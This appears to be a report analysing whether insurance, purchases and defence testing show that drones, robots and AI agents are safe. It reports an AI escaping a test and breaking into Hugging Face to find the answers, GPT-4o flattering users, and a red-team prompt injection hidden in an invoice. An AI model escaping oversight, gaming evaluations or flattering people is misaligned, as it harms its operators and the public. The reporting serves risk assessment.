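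Officials also said the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that the cuts caused a particular failure. But fewer testers will find fewer faults, so a lack of reported problems is poor evidence that the cuts were harmless. DOT&E maintains in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to ensure adequate testing. Even if that is true of the programmes still on its list, it is not evidence that those no longer on it were adequately tested.

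At $1 billion, Drone Dominance is probably too small to count as a major programme, which would get this scrutiny automatically. Each drone is cheap, but a fault in a shared fuze or software update could affect tens of thousands of them.

### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules for military AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover AI throughout its life, in everything from office software to weapons. Project teams must assess ethical risks as well as legal and safety ones, with more scrutiny where the possible harm is greater. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for applying the rules.

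Britain's JSP 936 covers software that recommends targets, even when a person makes the final choice. The American directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, but whether a weapon needs senior review depends on whether it can select and engage targets itself. Britain's broader approach would cover more of the software that directs weapons, but it gives project teams more room to decide how much evidence is enough.

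JSP 936 adds to Britain's existing military safety rules, which normally require a safety case. In military aviation, a named commander called a duty holder is personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The duty holder must stop the flying if new evidence shows that the risk is too high. An American official who accepts a risk before fielding may have left the post by the time such evidence appears, so Britain's arrangement is better suited to software that changes after delivery. But both countries rely on people inside the armed forces to object to systems the armed forces want.

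### How the law protects contractors

A small drone company could not pay for a disaster at an ammunition depot, and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets the US government indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work. If an accident causes $300 million of damage and an indemnified contractor has $50 million of insurance, the government could pay the other $250 million. Protection generally ends if the company's senior managers acted in bad faith or with wilful misconduct.

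Contractors also have a defence in court, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash because he couldn't get out through the escape hatch, which opened outward against the water. A jury awarded his family $725,000, but an appeals court threw out the award. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

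1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The rationale for the defence is that the government should be free to trade some safety for military performance, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to it anyway. The defence fits a helicopter hatch better than an off-the-shelf drone. If the government asked only for a 10 km range and a $5,000 price, it may not have approved a precise specification for whatever later went wrong. A contractor that updates its software without government review could lose the defence for the same reason.

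The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology, such as a system that stops hostile drones at a stadium. The Department of Homeland Security reviews the product and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. If terrorists attack and the product fails, the seller's liability can't exceed that amount, and victims can't collect punitive damages. If the product has passed a more demanding review, courts also presume that the government contractor defence applies. The act gives insurers a role in the decision again, but only for claims arising from terrorism, so it wouldn't help Neros if an Archer injured a marine in training.

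These protections weaken contractors' incentive to take care. Under the *Boyle* test, a contractor must disclose the dangers it knows about, but it gains nothing by looking for more. The government can correct this by writing a hazard search into the contract and paying for the work.

The government's incentive to buy safe systems is weaker than its losses suggest. American service members generally can't sue it for injuries connected with their service. The Department of Veterans Affairs pays disability compensation from its own budget, so the programme that bought a dangerous drone may pay nothing. British service members can sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence, though not for decisions in the heat of battle. Foreign civilians hurt in American combat operations usually depend on discretionary payments.

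Future sales give contractors another reason to be careful. Neros's 14,000-drone order is worth far more than its first order, and a company whose drones injured their operators might lose the next contract. But this incentive works only if units report accidents and the Pentagon counts them when it ranks the companies. A ranking based mainly on range and hits rewards companies for spending money on those rather than on safety.

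### When waiting costs lives

The case for accepting autonomous systems quickly is strongest during a war. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and Russia learns from every use of its autonomous drones. Machines can also take risks that people would otherwise have to take. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS argues that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", and wants the military to experiment with autonomy in exercises before the next conflict.

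Suppose a new drone would save three soldiers a month by replacing dangerous patrols, and six more months of testing has a 30% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people. Waiting would lead to 18 deaths on patrol and prevent an average of six from the fault, so a commander at war should field the drone now. In peacetime there are no dangerous patrols to replace. If there is a 10% chance that war will start as the six months begin, waiting would lead to an average of only 1.8 deaths on patrol and still prevent six from the fault, so the military should finish the tests.

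The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon a war might come and how many serious faults remain. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons as an effort to reform lengthy approvals. The memo is easier to justify for a base already under attack. The people who cut a test to save time are rarely beside the weapon when it fails. Civilians near a target have even less say over testing than soldiers do, and a drone that misidentifies one vehicle in 100 could pass a short trial and still kill many civilians.

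Some testing can be done faster without becoming less thorough. In a separate report, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The military could also release the first few hundred drones to units that report every misfire and lost link, and require a new signature before releasing the other 59,000.

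## What being insured or bought shows about safety

Unlike the Pentagon, the logistics company can't easily do without an insurer. Once it has a policy for its ten warehouse robots, its managers may treat the insurer's decision to cover them as a finding that they are safe. The manufacturer will probably encourage this, and mention that a well-known company has already bought the robots. How much the managers can learn about safety from these decisions depends on why the insurer and the other company made them.

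### What the inference assumes

"An insurer covered it, so it is safe" is a reasonable inference only if four things are true:

1. The insurer can see how dangerous the robot is.
2. It would lose money if it misjudged the danger.
3. Its losses would include every harm that matters.
4. Its price depends on how careful the customer is as well as on how many robots the customer runs.

Insurers often check a customer's answers only after the customer makes a claim, because this costs much less than checking every applicant. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain this in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which the Cato Institute published in condensed form. Applicants still have a reason to be honest, because the insurer can refuse to pay if they lied. But a company can hold a policy for years before anyone checks what it told the insurer.

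An insurer that misjudges the risk may not lose much if the policy limit is low or it has plenty of reinsurance. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies without much analysis and waiting for claims to come in. They may even charge too little, to win customers and collect data sooner. So a cheap policy on a new kind of robot may mean that the insurer is accepting a lower premium to find out how dangerous the robot is.

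Philip Koopman, who worked on UL 4600, rejects insurance as evidence of safety. He points out that an insurer can cover a dangerous activity as long as the premiums make a profit across all its customers, as they can for skydiving, rocket launches and ships in pirate waters. If one robot is ten times as dangerous as another, the insurer can charge about ten times as much and cover both.

Koopman also shows that insurance premiums can be a poor measure of the risk of death. American motorcyclists die nearly 27 times as often per mile as people in cars, but their insurance costs about half as much, mainly because motorcycle crashes do less damage to property. Motorcyclists also ride fewer miles a year, which explains some of the difference. Similarly, a warehouse robot that rarely damages anything but occasionally cripples someone could be cheap to insure.

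Even an insurer that charges careful companies less may not do much to change how they behave. Suppose a robotaxi costs $1 a mile to run, including 5 cents for insurance. Making the car perfectly safe would save at most those 5 cents, and a company in a hurry to expand may see more profit in cutting the other 95 cents.

### What a price or a refusal reveals

Koopman's objection is right about the mere fact that a system is insured. But insurers also set prices and sometimes refuse coverage, and buyers can learn something from both.

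Suppose a buyer thinks a robot is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that an insurer would cover 90% of safe robots and 60% of dangerous ones. If the insurer covers this one, the probability that it is safe rises only from 50% to 60%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

If the insurer turns it down, the probability falls to 20%:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

An insurer's refusal therefore deserves more attention than an acceptance, if the insurer refused because of the robot. Flock stopped insuring drones because it had too few customers, not because of a problem with the drones. The buyer should ask why the insurer refused, and a broker can often find out.

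The price of a policy gives a rough upper limit on how risky the insurer thinks the system is. If an insurer charges $10,000 for a $1 million policy and expects a profit, it must put the chance of a full $1 million loss this year below one in 100. That is not a demanding standard, because 500 such customers would pay $5 million in premiums a year, enough to cover four full losses with $1 million left over.

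Comparing quotes is more useful, as long as they have the same limit, deductible and exclusions. If an insurer wants three times as much to cover one robot as another in the same warehouse, the buyer should find out why. The reason may only be that the robot is unfamiliar, since insurers often charge more when they are unsure about a new risk.

Insurers can sometimes price a risk well with very little data. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time had estimated one every 20,000. But Trout also found that insurers failed badly when they had not thought of a risk, as with terrorism before September 2001 and business closures in a pandemic. A price reflects only the hazards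 the insurer had in mind, so the buyer should ask what they were. An analysis that outsiders can check, such as Swiss Re's study of Waymo's claims, is much better evidence of safety than a price.

### Whether insurers make their customers more careful

An insurance policy might also make the robots safer after the company buys it. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often do a regulator's job, sometimes better than regulators do. Insurers charge careful customers less, send engineers to inspect landfills, teach employers how to avoid injuries, pay for safety research, and refuse claims from customers who lied. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff sort such activities into seven categories, including contract design and work with public regulators.

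The argument relies on competition. Suppose a $1,000 guard rail would prevent $3,000 of expected claims a year. An insurer can require the rail, cut its premium by $2,000 and take customers from its rivals, and the customers still save money after paying for the rail. An insurer loses profit if it gets these figures wrong, whereas a government agency that gets them wrong doesn't pay for the accidents.

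Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that this view overstates how much insurance reduces harm. They argued that insurance creates moral hazard, because insured customers have less reason to be careful, and that deductibles and inspections mostly just undo some of that effect. To show that insurance reduces harm, one would have to show that customers are safer than they would be with no insurance at all.

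Competition can also discourage insurers from paying for safety. If an insurer spends $5,000 on engineers who make a warehouse safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the warehouse a lower premium the next year.

Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that insurers can profit from greater danger because it increases demand for their policies. When cyber insurers pay ransoms, for example, the money helps hackers carry out more attacks. The payments have this effect whether or not insurers want more hacking. But an insurer that has already sold a year's policies does better if its customers have fewer losses that year.

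### Trout's model

Trout tries to work out when each side is right. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that would benefit if policymakers came to see insurance as a safety measure. He discloses this and says the company did not fund the research. His paper relies mainly on economic theory, and he wants more empirical testing of the model, so the paper is more useful for deciding what to ask about an insurer than for predicting what will happen.

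The model starts with how much care would be worthwhile if everyone paid for the harm they caused. Suppose a robot operator has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident. Staff training that costs $2,000 a year and cuts the chance by 0.3 percentage points is worthwhile, because it prevents $30,000 of expected harm. So are better sensors that cost $30,000 and cut the chance by another 0.5 points, which prevents $50,000.

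Next, Trout adds factors that distort the operator's incentives. If this operator has only $1 million, it cannot lose more than that, however bad the accident. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. With its losses capped, training saves it an expected $3,000 and the sensors $5,000, so it buys only the training. Other distortions Trout lists include races for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that competitors can copy for free.

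Once the operator has a $10 million policy with no deductible, an accident costs it nothing, so it drops the training as well. To correct this moral hazard, the insurer can lower the premium by $30,000 for training and $50,000 for sensors, and the operator then buys both.

| Situation | What the operator buys | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| It would have to pay for all the harm | Training and sensors | $20,000 |
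| It has $1 million and no insurance | Training | $70,000 |
| It has insurance at a price that ignores safety | Neither | $100,000 |
| It has insurance at a price that reflects both safeguards | Training and sensors | $20,000 |

The net effect of insurance is the change from the $70,000 of yearly harm without it. In the table, insurance either prevents $50,000 of harm a year or adds $30,000. An insurer that required only training would bring the harm back to $70,000, which is the damage control that Abraham and Schwarcz describe. For an operator rich enough to pay for everything itself, insurance could not reduce the harm below $20,000 and might increase it.

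With a $1 million policy limit, the sensors would save the insurer only $5,000 a year, so it would have no reason to offer a discount large enough to pay for them. The operator has little reason to buy the $10 million policy voluntarily, since the premium would be at least ten times its own expected loss, so somebody else, such as the site owner or the state, would have to require it.

Trout then asks which insurers are likely to make the effort. Industry insiders told him that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. Specialist insurers and customer-owned mutuals have the best records. American Nuclear Insurers, for instance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its prices partly on the results. It also helps if the law makes clear who is liable, because otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper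 to pay for lawyers than for safeguards.

The studies he cites fit this pattern fairly well. Insurance seems to have reduced rare, severe pollution such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it did little to reduce frequent, minor pollution and sometimes made it worse.

On these criteria, the insurer of ten warehouse robots will probably do very little to examine them. The manufacturer's product liability insurer has a better reason to do so, because it is exposed to claims over every robot the manufacturer sells. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that such insurers collect details of a product's design, inspection and quality control. The logistics company may therefore learn more by asking what the manufacturer's insurer required than by asking its own insurer.

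### Boilers, electrical goods, cars and computers

Steam boilers are probably the best historical case for insurers. In the 1850s, American boilers exploded almost once every four days, according to HSB, founded in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its founders thought that regular inspections would make boilers safer, and that having to pay for explosions would give the company a reason to inspect the boilers properly.

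Boiler insurers spent about half their premiums on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written about 50 years after HSB began. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous.

Some of those dangerous boilers would surely have exploded. But Fitch doesn't compare insured boilers with similar uninsured ones, so his figures don't show how many explosions the insurers prevented. Regulation also worked. Locomotive boilers were mostly uninsured and exploded often, but explosions fell noticeably after federal regulators began controlling their design, construction and inspection. After a boiler explosion and fire killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, governments passed stricter laws. Most of the improvement in safety seems to have come from inspection, and insurance was one way to pay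 for it.

No insurer could test every electric lamp and switch in the buildings it covered, so property insurers paid for common standards and tests. Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, began in the 1890s in partnership with the insurance industry. Trout gives no estimate of how many fires this prevented. Still, a laboratory's mark on a lamp is better evidence of the lamp's safety than a fire policy on the building, because someone tested that kind of lamp against a fixed standard. A homeowner could also use the mark without knowing anything about the insurer.

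Similarly, American car insurers use crash tests, through IIHS, to rate how well cars protect people, and they publish the results. They also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout says this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. It probably did, but so did better roads, seat belts and medical care, and the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to insurers. Narrower evidence suggests that the ratings reflect safety on the road. Matthew Brumbelow, whom Trout cites, found that IIHS's headlight ratings were correlated with crash rates at night.

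The evidence on individual car policies is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them, in return for a possible discount, were safer to begin with and became 30% safer once monitoring started. Both findings can be true, because an ordinary policy covers part of the cost of a careless driver's crash, while a monitored driver can lose the discount by driving carelessly. The equivalent of this monitoring for robots would be a live feed of falls and emergency stops.

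The critics' main example is cyber insurance. In 2012 American officials hoped it would spread good security practices, much as fire insurance had spread sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers sent companies long questionnaires, from which they could learn that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Most then based the premium on the company's revenue and industry, so spending more on security did little to reduce it. Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

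Cyber insurers have sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe how the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack may discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, in case a plaintiff obtains the report. That can reduce the insurer's payout while leaving the next company just as exposed. If the same thing happened after a robot injured someone in a warehouse, the warehouse's safety engineer might never find out what caused the injury.

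Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, claims took only 32.4% of their premiums. He attributes the bad years of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, but that can't be the whole explanation if the surge began in 2019. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call American cyber insurance a thriving $16.6 billion business. An insurer can profit steadily from customers who get hacked at a predictable rate, so neither the low claims in 2017 nor the size of the market is evidence that customers became more secure.

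A better argument for the insurers is that they pushed companies to adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with making it standard. Trout adds that some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form. These are improvements, though neither source measures how many attacks they prevented. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more pessimistic, arguing that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify what customers were doing.

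Trout points out that even crude pricing has some effect. If the premium depends on fleet size, a company that doubles its fleet has to pay more, which may slow its expansion. But the premium would be the same for 100 well-maintained robots as for 100 neglected ones.

### When a large customer has already bought it

A buyer's decision rests on assumptions similar to an insurer's. GXO could judge the risk well because it ran a pilot with Digit before committing. Other customers may choose a robot because it is cheap, because politicians favour a domestic manufacturer or because they need one by next month.

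The Pentagon's Drone Dominance orders depended on price, quick delivery and the origin of parts as well as on performance in simulated combat. A fire service considering a version of one of these drones could learn from the order that the drone flies a long way and has an acceptable supply chain, but very little about the danger to people underneath.

A customer may also have less to lose from an accident than its size suggests. If the manufacturer has promised to pay for every injury, the customer can risk buying a robot it doesn't fully trust. A company with billions in the bank can also survive an accident that would bankrupt a smaller one.

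Later buyers may simply copy the first ones. Suppose a new robot is equally likely to be good or bad, and each company runs a short test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The first two companies follow their own results, and both buy. A third company, which can see the purchases but not the tests, can work out the probability that the robot is good:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

If the third company's own test goes badly, the probability drops to 70%, which is still above 50%, so the company buys anyway. Every later company is in the same position, and the robot could end up with 100 customers because of two short tests. A bad robot has a 9% chance of passing both. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen even if every company acts sensibly on what it knows.

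It is unclear how often robot buyers copy each other in this way, but a cautious buyer can guard against it by asking earlier customers for their test results. The fourth company would then learn of the third's bad result. Repeat orders are also better evidence than first orders, because a customer that orders 50 more robots after running ten for a year knows about every fall, which it couldn't have known when it bought the first ten.

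Insurers and buyers can also end up relying on each other. Trout says that proof of insurance helps young AI companies win over wary customers. A robot start-up could show its policy to a customer and its customer list to an insurer, and each might assume that the other had examined the robot.

### Questions to ask about an acceptance

A manager who hears that a system has an insurer or a famous customer can usually find out how much that is worth with a few questions:

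- What did the insurer or customer examine for itself, and was it the version now on offer?
- If the system kills someone, how much would the insurer or customer lose after limits, reinsurance and indemnities?
- Which injuries or losses would fall on somebody else?
- Would it have refused, or changed the price or terms, if the system had been twice as dangerous?
- Has it ever turned down a similar system, and why?
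- Did it rely on another company's decision, and if so, what had that company tested?
- Has it renewed the policy or ordered more since seeing a full year of accidents and near misses?

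## Insuring AI software and agents

The logistics company may also want to use an AI agent, a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries out tasks such as booking trucks and paying suppliers. Like the robots, the agent is an autonomous system without a certificate. If it paid a fraudulent $200,000 invoice, or told a customer that a chemical was safe to store near food and somebody fell ill, the company would probably look first to its existing insurance.

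Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), general liability, professional liability and cyber policies absorbed AI losses because nothing in the policies excluded them. Insurers call this silent cover. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer can't be sure a claim will be paid. CSIS gives the example of Meta. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

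*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover in March 2026. It also cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, but the underwriters were probably too optimistic.

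One in five insurance professionals surveyed by the broker Gallagher said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026).

### What the new exclusions remove

In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management describes the coverage each one removes.

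| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel, so with CG 40 48 in its policy, the logistics company would still have cover if the agent's advice made someone ill, but not if the agent libelled a competitor. CG 40 47 would exclude both.

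The forms define generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That could cover much more than chatbots. If the warehouse robots use a language model to interpret spoken orders, an insurer might argue that an injury arose out of generative AI. Lyons worries about a badly adjusted camera system that approves a whole run of defective products. The insurer and the customer could argue at length over whether such a system creates "responses". Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

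None of the three forms changes whether the fake invoice is covered, because general liability insurance mostly doesn't cover purely financial losses. A company would claim for those under its crime, cyber or professional liability policy. According to *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026), insurers are adding AI exclusions to cyber and professional liability policies too. One of the broadest, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI in the lawsuit.

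The wording of a cyber policy can also affect whether it covers what an agent does. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. CSIS reports that a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their cyber policies define "user". If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions. Eleven days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Verisk had confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agents.

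### Permission to exclude is not an exclusion

Insurers usually have to file new policy wording with state regulators. More than 60 insurance groups had filed AI exclusions by the summer of 2026, according to CSIS. The Information reported in April that regulators had approved over 80% of requests, and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* says these came from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. But the research firm Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41% and rejected less than 1%, according to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The other filings were presumably pending or didn't need approval. By either figure, regulators are doing little to stop the exclusions.

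Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer still has to add it to a customer's policy, usually at the annual renewal. AIG filed an exclusion and said it had no current plans to use it. An insurer may also hesitate to add one because the customer can move to a rival that doesn't exclude AI.

Insurers have adopted the exclusions more slowly than some people expected. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. His company sells cover to businesses that lose it through the exclusions. In April 2026, a Gallagher broker had seen only "a few carriers" starting to adopt them, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (2026). In July, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers were using them. *Think-tank warns brokers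 against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI in September. By October, brokers were warning that exclusions were spreading, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026).

CSIS also cites a chart as evidence of a retreat. The chart compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. This evidence is weak because the chart is adapted from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed, and because many of the gaps are normal. For example, an employment policy wouldn't pay for a product recall whether or not AI caused it.

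A company can only find out how far its insurance covers AI by reading its own renewal documents. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through definitions and application questions as well as through an obvious AI exclusion.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern whether an insurer can calculate the risk: whether losses are random, how large the worst one could be, how large the average one is, how often losses happen, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. The other four concern whether customers can afford the premium, whether the policy limit is high enough for them, and whether the insurance fits public policy and the law.

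The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. CSIS gives two incompatible accounts of the results. In one place it lists maximum loss, loss frequency and hidden information as failures, with the other six criteria at risk. Elsewhere it lists average loss as a failure instead of loss frequency, and says that AI is under strain on five criteria and passes one. The Association's own summary in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) names maximum loss, average loss and hidden information as the worst problems. The Association says insurers have too little data on loss frequency, but it expects enough losses to learn from in the medium term.

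The maximum loss is unclear because one faulty system can repeat a mistake across many people before anyone notices. A diagnostic program could misread thousands of patients' scans, whereas a doctor who misreads one scan harms one patient.

Average losses are hard to estimate because past cases are few and vary widely. CSIS lists a C$812 award over Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It wrongly attributes all four to AI "confidently generating false content". Criminals used AI to deceive Arup, and Anthropic's case was about the material it used for training. An underwriter who insures customer service chatbots can ignore both, so the range of losses for any one use should be much narrower than CSIS suggests.

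An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones may lose the careful ones. Suppose careful companies have expected losses of $10,000 a year from their agents and careless ones $50,000. If the insurer charged everyone $30,000 plus expenses, many careful companies would go without cover, leaving it with mostly careless customers and a premium too low to cover their losses. Economists call this adverse selection. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 businesses and found that those that had suffered severe AI failures were keener on insurance, which is what early adverse selection would look like.

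The Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion. A risk that doesn't meet a criterion is harder to insure, but some insurers are covering AI anyway.

### One model behind many policies

AI agents also create accumulation risk, because many of them depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers AI agents at 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 0.2%.

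Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same AI model, and half of each company's risk comes from flaws in that model that would affect every company at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that the insurer has to pay $1 billion. Selling more policies makes that payout larger, because the same flaw would affect the new customers too.

The real market is fairly close to this example. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because the model was flattering people and reinforcing delusions. Every business that relied on the updated model received the change at about the same time.

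Trout and colleagues point out that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps if a model stops working, but not if the model keeps running and gives bad advice for a month, because nobody knows to switch.

Other causes could produce many losses at once. A court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something they all do. Hackers could find an attack that works on nearly every agent. Agents that deal with each other could set off a chain of bad decisions, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes.

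Insurers currently limit these risks by keeping policy limits low and excluding large failures at the companies that supply the models. Trout and colleagues recommend the exclusion for now. It protects the insurer but leaves the customer uncovered for a loss it can do little to prevent. A company buying AI insurance should check for this exclusion first. It should also keep good logs, because without them neither side may be able to show whether the model or the company's own software was at fault.

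### How an underwriter can examine an agent

Questionnaires are the cheapest method. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, and make the answers a condition of cover. The answers can reveal that a company has never thought about AI governance, but they can also be true and misleading. A company can truthfully say that a person reviews its agent's payments even if that person approves 500 an hour, which is too fast to check each one carefully.

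An audit checks more of this. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), insures only agents certified under its own standard, AIUC-1. Outside testers evaluate each agent every quarter. For software that changes every few weeks, quarterly tests are much better than an annual form, though an agent could still change a good deal between them. AIUC-1 is a private standard, so the certificate is not a regulator's approval.

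Testers can also try to make the agent misbehave, which engineers call red teaming. For example, they might hide an instruction in an invoice to change the supplier's bank details. Such tests can reveal differences between products that look alike. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from similarly capable models made by several companies, the results varied widely, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed.

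Trout and colleagues want underwriters to use test scores in place of some of the missing claims data. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. In a test with 5,000 realistic requests it wrongly pays ten, and a wrong payment costs $150 on average:

100,000 × (10 / 5,000) × $150 = $30,000 a year

An insurer that aims to spend 60% of premiums on claims would charge $50,000. With ten errors in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the expected loss is about $14,000 to $55,000. That is still much narrower than the range an underwriter could get from one new customer's claims record, and the insurer can repeat the test when the agent changes.

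The method works less well for disasters. If none of the 5,000 test cases led to a catastrophic mistake, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about one in 1,700. At 100,000 requests a year, that still allows up to 60 catastrophes. Red teaming may show that a trick works on 2% of attempts, but not how many criminals will try it. A developer can also train its agent to do well on a familiar test, so the insurer should keep some of the test cases secret.

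### Five kinds of AI cover

Several insurers and start-ups now sell affirmative cover, which explicitly names AI as an insured risk. Their policies differ mainly in what has to go wrong before the insurer pays.

| Seller | What it covers | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses when an AI system performs worse than an agreed level | Experts examine the system first and base the price on its error rate |
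| Armilla | Legal costs, damages and liabilities from AI errors and poor performance, and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Claims by others over AI output, including financial loss, copyright, libel, injury and leaked data | For companies using other firms' AI; excludes AI developers and companies that modify models |
| CFC | AI risks named within seven of its existing types of policy | Began in June 2026 |
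| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer; requires AIUC-1 certification |

Munich Re's approach is the closest to a warranty. Suppose a policy guarantees that a mortgage-screening tool will misjudge no more than 2% of applications. If the tool misjudges 3% of 10,000 applications, the policy can pay for the loss without a lawsuit. This protects well against a mediocre tool, but one disastrous mistake in 10,000 applications raises the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so it might not trigger a payment.

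Testudo is better suited to the logistics company, which uses an agent that someone else built. Testudo promises not to require invasive, time-consuming audits, so its policy is easy to buy but is weak evidence that the agent is safe. AXA XL instead offers an addition to its cyber policies for companies that develop or run their own generative AI. The Geneva Association notes that the addition may not cover businesses that only use a service like ChatGPT.

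Chaucer and Axis, two insurers at Lloyd's, back the policies that Armilla sells, so a customer should ask how much Armilla itself would lose on a bad risk.

Paid claims would be the best test of these policies, because they would show how insurers interpret their own wording. CSIS describes all five products without reporting a claim paid under any of them. Insurers have already paid some AI claims under ordinary policies, according to the law professors Abraham and Sharkey, who think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. A buyer should ask each seller how many claims it has received, how many it paid, and why it refused the others.

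### The July 2026 blueprint

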